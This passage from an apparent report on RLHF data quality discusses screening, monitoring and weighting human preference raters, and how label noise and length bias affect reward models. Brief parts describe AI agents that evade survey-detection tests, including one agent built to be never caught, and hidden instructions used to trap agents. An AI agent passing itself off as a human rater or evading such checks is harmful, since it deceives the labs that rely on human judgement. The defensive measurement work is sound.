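A mirror-task test is especially easy to pass with AI help because its items need answers that careful people agree on, and AI models usually get such items right. Liu and colleagues even use a reward model's certainty to choose their gold items. A current chatbot would very probably get all ten items in the example test right, including those about the price of the coat and the notice period in the lease.

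Checks during the work have the same weakness. A chatbot will do well on hidden gold items and will usually give the same answer twice when one response is clearly better. A rater who copies its answers may therefore look like the most careful person on the team.

If raters use a chatbot to choose their labels, the lab pays human wages for labels it could have bought from an AI company for much less. The labels will also reflect the chatbot's biases. Suppose 30% of raters use the same chatbot, which always picks the more formal of two equally good responses, and the other raters are evenly divided. The formal response will win 65% of the time, and a reward model that fits these labels will score it about 0.6 higher.

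Some uses of AI are harmless, such as translating an unfamiliar phrase, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use as cheating. A lab should tell raters in writing which uses it allows.

### What detection can achieve

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 tests detect AI agents. They gave the tests to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to participants from seven recruitment sites. Some tests wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people tested in person, so a high failure rate on those tests would be weak evidence of AI use.

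The best test examined typing, including speed, evenness and suspicious pasting. It flagged nearly every agent that worked without human help and none of the people tested in person. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. The MTurk figure may include humans who pasted in answers they had looked up.

Agents were sometimes harder to catch when a person helped them. The five tests flagged only two-thirds of the surveys that ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, completed with a person's help. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never caught. Zhang and colleagues don't consider that agent a serious threat to surveys, because it cost $6.23 to run and took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that paid $1.

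That reassurance doesn't apply to labelling jobs. The agent costs about $16.60 an hour to run, slightly less than an $18 wage and far less than an attorney's $400. Attorneys' work is therefore the most tempting to fake, and a lab that hires attorneys loses the most if a chatbot does it.

Raters give preference labels by clicking, so a typing test has nothing to measure during ordinary labelling. A lab could ask raters to type a reason for a few randomly chosen labels and record how they type it. A rater could still retype a chatbot's reason by hand, but the time this takes removes some of the benefit of cheating.

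*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reviews other defences. Researchers can hide instructions in text that software reads and people can't see, but advanced agents may ignore them, and a rater can avoid them by sending a chatbot a photograph of the screen. Researchers can also present the task as images, but many models now read images. Copying and pasting is a useful warning sign, though not proof. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, and many of their answers seemed AI-written. Blocking paste makes cheating harder but also removes this warning sign.

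The strongest check that Rilla and colleagues list is a live video session. A lab could watch each rater label 30 pairs, then compare the rater's speed and accuracy with their usual work. A rater who is slower and less accurate in the session may have been relying on a chatbot, or may be nervous about being watched.

A lab can also look for copying without a camera by checking how often a rater agrees with a particular chatbot on close pairs. Suppose a careful person agrees with it on 65% of them, and someone copying it agrees on 95%. If the lab flags anyone who agrees on at least 26 of 30 close pairs, it will flag 98% of the copiers and fewer than 1% of the careful people. The 65% and 95% are invented, and a lab would have to measure the real rates with raters it had watched. It should also investigate before accusing anyone, because some people share a chatbot's tastes without copying it.

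### A monitoring scheme and its cost

A lab can watch for declining effort by mixing new gold items and pairs the rater has already labelled into the paid work. Repeated pairs don't need an answer key, so the lab can draw them from the ordinary work, including the close calls that gold items leave out.

In the lightest scheme that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, 5% to 8% of each rater's items are repeats. A repeat should come at least 20 items after the original, and in a different session if possible, because 20 pairs take only about 40 minutes and a rater may remember a striking response for longer than that. The lab should also swap the positions of the two responses in the repeat.

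In their cost example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250. Each rater then gets 100 repeats, far more than the 15 to 20 that Ghafouri and colleagues consider the minimum for judging one person. At a 5% rate, a rater reaches that minimum only after labelling 300 to 400 items. For someone who will label only 100 pairs, repeats would have to make up 15% to 20% of the work, so gold items are a better choice.

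Even 20 repeats are only enough to catch the worst raters. Suppose, as before, that attentive raters match on 95% of repeats and raters who attend to 60% of items match on 77%. A lab that requires 17 matches out of 20 will still pass 29% of the less attentive group. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on how consistent people are on clear cases. The lab should allow more reversals on harder pairs, or it will penalise raters for being given difficult work.

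A fuller scheme for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs might look like this, at the same $0.50 a label:

| Check | Amount | Extra pay | Mainly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gold items | 32 | $16 | Inattention on clear pairs | Raters who copy a good chatbot |
| Repeated pairs with sides swapped | 50 | $25 | Random clicking, always choosing one side | Always choosing the longer response, copying a chatbot |
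| Typed reasons, at a minute each | 20 | $5 | Pasted or machine-typed text | Reasons retyped by hand |
| Labelling on a video call | 30 of the ordinary pairs | None | Reliance on a chatbot | Effort that falls when the call ends |

The extra pay is $46 on top of $500, or about 9%, and the call takes an hour of a supervisor's time. Writing the gold items costs more, but many raters can share them. If 400 raters each need 32 items and the lab retires an item after 20 uses, it needs 640 items. At five minutes each, writing them takes about 53 hours of expert work for a project that produces 400,000 labels.

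The lab should look at recent results rather than the average since the rater started, because a bad fortnight barely changes an average over months of good work. But it can't react to every mistake. The scheme gives about 28 checks, made up of gold items and repeats, for every 340 ordinary labels. If the lab allows three mistakes, as in the 28-item hiring test, it will catch a rater whose attention has fallen to 60% about nine times out of ten. By then that rater will have given about 78 wrong labels on clear pairs, compared with 17 from a careful one. Holding back each batch until its checks are complete keeps most of the inattentive rater's wrong labels out of the training data.

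A careful rater still has about a one in seven chance of failing at least one of three rounds, so automatic dismissal would remove many good people from a long project. A person should look at the mistakes first, as Ghafouri and colleagues also advise. A rater who failed by bad luck will probably do well on another set of gold items, and a tired one may only need shorter sessions.

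## Whether filtering raters improves the reward model

Testing and monitoring raters is worth the money only if better labels lead to a better reward model. The gain depends mostly on what careless raters do instead of reading. Random clicking wastes labels, but a shared habit, such as choosing the longer response, trains the reward model to make the same mistake.

### What random clicking costs

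Suppose a share c of the labels are coin flips. If attentive raters choose response A with probability p, the overall share of labels for A is

(1 − c)p + c/2

This is the formula from *How Humans Help LLMs*, with 1 − c in place of the attention rate h. Subtracting one half leaves (1 − c)(p − ½), so coin flips move every preference closer to an even split without reversing it. With enough labels, a reward model will still rank the responses correctly.

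A lab needs more labels to detect a preference when some of the labels are coin flips. If the share of coin flips, c, is 0.3, a preference of 55% to 45% appears in the data as 53.5% to 46.5%, which is only 70% as far from even. The random variation in the count stays about the same, so detecting the preference takes about twice as many labels (1/0.7²). Near an even split, each label is therefore worth about (1 − c)² of a clean one, or 49%. If the lab could delete exactly the coin flips, it would keep 70% of its labels, all of them clean, which would raise the value of the data from 49% to 70% of a fully clean set.

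If the lab wants to know how strong a preference is, coin flips do more damage on clear pairs than on close ones. At p = 0.95, the same 30% of coin flips leaves each label with about 15% of the information a clean one would give about that strength, though the lab can still tell which response is better from very few labels.

These figures assume that raters guess equally often on every pair, that their guesses are independent, and that the filter makes no mistakes. A lab also filters people, not individual labels, so the gain depends on who does the guessing. In each of the following pools, 30% of labels are coin flips. The percentages compare the value of the data with that of an equal number of clean labels:

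| Pool | Use every label | Keep only fully careful raters | Weight raters by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of raters always guess | 49% | 70% | 70% |
| Half of raters guess 60% of the time | 49% | 50% | 58% |
| Every rater guesses 30% of the time | 49% | Nobody left | 49% |

Deleting careless raters' labels helps a lot in the first pool but very little in the second, because the careless raters there still read 40% of their pairs.

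Testing raters before they start work also saves the lab from paying for those labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 300 guess, 300 attend to 60% of items and 400 are careful. Without a test, each label is worth 34% of a clean one. The ten-item test raises that to 73% and the 28-item test to 95%. To match 100,000 clean labels, the lab would have to buy about 297,000 labels with no test, 138,000 after the short test or 105,000 after the long one. If people stay as careful on the job as they were on the test, the long test saves about $96,000 at $0.50 a label and costs at most $4,200 in candidates' pay.

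More data improves a reward model only slowly, though. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite an estimate that doubling a set of summary comparisons improved accuracy by 1.1%. In their own experiments, the data set that benefited most gained 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. Moving from 34% to 95% is equivalent to one and a half doublings, so at those rates the long test would add about 1.6 to 7 points of accuracy.

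### When more labels don't help

More data can't remove a bias that raters share, as the earlier example of raters who always choose the longer response showed. Such a bias can also give the worse response most of the labels. For example, when the shorter response is slightly better, 40% of attentive raters might still choose the longer one. If 30% of all raters choose by length alone and the rest are attentive, the longer response gets 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3, or 58% of the labels. If that 30% chose at random instead, it would get 43%.

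The next table gives the chance that most labels favour the better response:

| Labels on pairs like this | 30% of raters flip a coin | 30% always choose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 29% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.99% | Almost never |

Collecting more labels corrects the first problem and makes the lab more certain of the wrong answer in the second.

Even imperfect filtering can fix this. On these pairs, the longer response gets most of the labels only if more than one rater in six chooses by length. A test that cut the share of such raters from 30% to 10% would leave the longer response with 46% of the labels, and the reward model would learn the right order. On closer pairs, the remaining 10% could still give the longer response a majority.

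### Surface features and attentive raters

People in a hurry probably judge responses by their surface, but the best-known evidence of this comes from people who were paying attention. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) hired native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on Prolific. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a response with one written for a different request. Raters marked down the mismatched response more than 97% of the time.

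Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively. One group of raters looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The raters underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious responses, 16 in ordinary ones and 22 in assertive ones. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that a different group gave. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because better responses may sound more assured, but the missed errors are harder to explain that way.

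An easy attention check would have admitted nearly all of these raters. Items like the one about the Great Wall, in which the confident response is wrong, would have been a better test. Some of the bias may remain even among raters who pass, because checking a fact takes longer than reading a sentence.

Length is a less clear case. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge the quality of legal work, estimates that about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the better output is associated with length. If raters chose the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would be associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good output as much as being shorter hurts it. It also can't separate bias from sound judgement, since a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better.

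### Experiments that add wrong labels

Several researchers have deliberately corrupted preference data to study the effect, most of them by reversing a share of the labels at random. Reversing 30% of the labels is equivalent to replacing 60% with coin flips, because a coin flip matches the original label half the time.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how labelling errors affect the finished language model. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers used the scores to label which response in each pair was better, deliberately making a controlled share of the labels wrong. They then trained the small model on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts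 a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and counted how often its new responses scored higher than those it had written before training.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong. If the errors came only from random clicking, the win rate would start falling steeply when 80% of labels were random, far more than a lab is likely to have.

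Other experiments looked at the reward model itself. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of labels in four public data sets. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of labels with arbitrary ones, which is closest to what a careless rater does. Converting everything to coin flips makes the results easier to compare:

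| Equivalent share of coin flips | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wu | Accuracy falls by 0.9 points |
| 25% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Benchmark score falls from 84.3% to 80.4% |
| 33% | Wu, smaller model | Average gap between scores halves |
| 50% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Benchmark score falls from 84.3% to 75.7% |
| 60% | Shen and colleagues | Accuracy is 79% to 95% of its peak |
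| 65% | Wu, larger model | Average gap between scores halves |

### Why the estimates of harm differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Accuracy counts only whether the better response gets the higher score. Suppose a reward model trained on clean labels scores one response 1.5 above another. If researchers reverse 30% of the labels and retrain the model, the gap will fall to about 0.5, but accuracy won't change because the same response still scores higher. Shen and colleagues found this shrinkage in their experiments, with predicted probabilities moving towards one half.

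The smaller gaps matter in the last stage of training, when the language model learns from the scores. Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so the lab can't correct them all by loosening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If 30% of the labels are coin flips, a gap of 0.2 falls to 0.14, while a gap of 4.6 falls to 1.7. The reward model still gives a very bad response a lower score, but the difference is much smaller than it should be.

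Percentages of peak accuracy can also understate how much a reward model has lost, because guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 70% to 65% keeps 93% of its peak accuracy but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing. In the worst case Shen and colleagues found, the model kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy. If that peak was 65%, its accuracy fell to 51%, barely better than guessing.

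Real data also contain errors from attentive raters. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences disagreed with experts'. If attentive raters disagree with experts on 25% of pairs, replacing 30% of their labels with random choices raises the disagreement to 32.5%. Because losses grow faster as errors accumulate, carelessness should do more harm in real data than in an experiment that starts from perfect labels.

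Real errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested an extreme version of uneven error by reversing every label on selected pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a pair with a large gap should move the scores most. Wu suggests that reward models learn more from pairs with small gaps.

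Random clicking wouldn't have that effect, because it reverses only half of the labels on close pairs, where attentive raters are already nearly evenly split. A habit shared by many raters could reverse most of them. Wu also found that the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when the labels were pure noise. A reward model that learns nothing useful may therefore still favour long responses.

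Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on pure noise chose no better than chance, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. Its own scores for the chosen responses still rose as it had more to choose from. That is bound to happen when a model picks the response it scores highest, but a lab that tracked only those scores would have seen it as steady improvement.

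### Better working conditions for the same raters

A lab may gain more by changing how raters work than by changing who they are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people check preference labels under three sets of conditions, each on a different but similar batch of pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model on each batch and averaged its scores across several benchmarks:

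| What raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidance for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance, but the third is much too large to be. Raters under the full procedure had to look up facts and have an AI model run any code, though they made the final decision themselves. Some of the improvement therefore comes from information that even a very careful rater would otherwise have lacked.

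The same project gives good evidence that data quality matters more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while a reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the checked mixture outperformed the best earlier open models. The checking removed or corrected bad pairs of every kind, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would come from excluding careless raters.

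A test is still necessary when raters have better working conditions, such as access to a search engine, because a careless rater can ignore it. But a lab that gives raters only two responses and a button to choose between them should probably pay for guidance first.

### Alternatives to screening

**Several labels per pair.** A lab can ask several people to judge each pair and take the majority choice. On a clear pair, a rater who attends to 60% of items is right 77% of the time. A majority of three such raters is right 87% of the time, and a majority of five 92%. One careful rater is right 95% of the time, so the five raters are less accurate and cost five times as much.

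Another option is to collect two labels for each pair and drop the pair if the labels differ. With two of these half-careful raters, the lab would lose 35% of its clear pairs, and 8% of the labels it kept would be wrong. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had two people label each item independently, discuss their differences and pass unresolved cases to other teams. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because its raters, a small group of PhD students, couldn't agree on them.

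Comparing several raters' labels for the same item can replace a screening test when a lab needs a small, reliable dataset, such as one for evaluating reward models, and already plans to pay several people to label each item. It doesn't protect against a bias the raters share, since three people who all prefer longer responses will agree.

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each rater's reliability without an answer key. It starts with the majority answer to each item and scores every rater against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who scored well, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. In a simple version, a rater who guesses gets a weight of 0, one who is right 77% of the time gets 1.2, and one who is right 95% of the time gets 2.9, which is enough to outvote two of the 77% raters.

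Weighting keeps the useful part of a half-careful rater's work, which is why it beat deletion in the second pool above. A lab that has already paid for many overlapping labels may not need a test. But many preference pairs get only one label, so weighting has no other labels to compare it with. Weighting also assumes that each item has a right answer, so it can underweight reliable raters who hold a minority view. Gold items avoid the need for overlap, and a lab could use qualification test scores as its first estimate of each rater's weight.

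**Noise-tolerant training.** If the lab knows the chance ε that a label is reversed, it can correct for this in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO, and the same correction works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

When a share c of labels are coin flips, ε is c/2 and the divisor is 1 − c. In the earlier example, where A scores 1.5 above B, the ordinary loss is 0.20 for a label that favours A and 1.70 for one that favours B. With 30% coin flips, ε is 0.15, and the corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.02. If every attentive rater prefers A, 85% of the labels will favour A, and the corrected losses will average 0.20, the same as the loss with clean labels.

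The correction therefore stops the gaps from shrinking, but it can't restore lost information. Near an even split, each label still carries 49% as much information as a clean one. If labels are cheap and raters guess at random at a known rate, a lab could use this correction and buy more labels instead of testing raters. Gold items are a good way to measure the rate.

The formula would be wrong for raters who choose by length, because their errors aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a different noise-tolerant method on both random label reversals and reversals that favour shorter responses, which is more realistic than testing on random noise alone.

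**Dropping doubtful pairs.** Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on all their data, then dropped the pairs to which it gave similar scores. They trained a second reward model on the rest and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with the preferred responses in the original data:

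| Language model | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate after dropping close pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |
| OpenLLaMA | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best results from the several cut-offs Lin and colleagues tried. Even so, random subsets did much worse. The reward models trained on filtered data were no more accurate than the others, but they were more confident. When the researchers instead kept the closest pairs, accuracy fell below 50%.

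Raters can also identify doubtful pairs themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

Dropping close pairs helps when labels are unreliable because the pairs are close. It does little about random clicking, which spoils labels on clear pairs as often as on close ones. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by dropping pairs on which their large reward model wasn't confident. This helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, but not when they were random. The same model defined the right answers, so a lab with an ordinary reward model should expect a smaller benefit. Dropping close pairs also throws away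 the judgements for which a lab most needs people.

AI raters don't get tired or skip the reading to finish sooner, but they can have biases of their own. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judgements in several languages, both slightly favoured longer responses, humans a little more than AI models. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found a stronger length bias in a small model than in larger ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported that filtering pairs with AI models alone improved their reward model by only 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. AI models have become much better since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

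A lab that uses one AI model for every label gets that model's biases in all of them. AI still makes sense for pairs with checkable answers, and the lab then doesn't need to test human raters for those pairs. The pairs left for people would mostly be close calls and matters of taste, where a test can check little more than whether raters are paying attention.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given raters a realistic test, let everyone label, and then compared a reward model trained on labels from those who passed with one trained on labels from those who failed. Liu and colleagues showed that raters who passed two realistic gold items were more accurate on other pairs (92.2% against 81.1%), but they did not train a reward model on the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that removing inconsistent raters changed some majority verdicts, but they did not train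 a reward model either.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing this with their simulated robots and cars. They trained reward models on crowdworkers' labels, then used those models to train driving policies. On the left turn across traffic, the policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained on computer-generated labels and 53% for one trained with a hand-designed reward. But they did not compare policies based on labels collected with and without the worked examples and filters that had improved label quality, so the result shows only that crowdworkers' labels can be good enough to train a useful reward model.

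*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement, while Anthropic, for its 2022 assistant, only banned a few whose data were very poor. But the two projects differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether screening improved the reward model.

A direct experiment would be affordable for a lab. It could recruit 200 people, give them all the 28-item test, and then have each of them label 500 randomly assigned pairs, whatever their score. At $0.50 a label and $4.20 a test, this would cost $50,840 in raters' pay. If 80 people passed, the lab could train these reward models:

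| Source of labels | Labels at equal count | Labels at an equal cost of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 raters who passed | 40,000 | 38,320 |
| 80 raters who failed | 40,000 | Not needed |
| 80 raters chosen at random | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The same random 80, weighted by test score | 40,000 | 39,328 |

Comparing the groups at equal label count shows whether raters who pass the test give better labels, while comparing them at equal cost shows whether testing is a better use of money than buying more labels. At equal cost, the raters who passed supply fewer labels because part of the budget went to testing all 200 people. If each rater labelled only 50 pairs, the same tests would take up 42% of a $2,000 budget, so the equal-cost result could differ for short jobs.

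Experts who didn't write the test's answer key should judge a separate set of pairs for the final comparison. Otherwise, the experiment might show only that the test selects raters who share its authors' opinions. The set should include close calls and pairs in which the longer or more confident response is worse. It also needs to be large. If two reward models disagree on 15% of pairs, about 3,000 pairs are enough to detect a 1.4-point difference in accuracy. The lab should repeat the training with different random samples of raters, because a few unusual raters could otherwise determine the result.

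Candidates also need a reason to try as hard on the test as they would if a job depended on it, such as a bonus for a high score. If they know that everyone will be hired, they may click through the test without trying, which would make it look better at spotting careless workers than it would be in real hiring. The lab should not tell raters their results until the labelling is over, since people who learn that they failed may put less effort into the paid work.

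The last step is to train a language model with each reward model and have new raters compare the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Lin and colleagues' reward models had similar accuracy but produced language models with very different win rates, so measuring accuracy alone could miss a benefit from screening.
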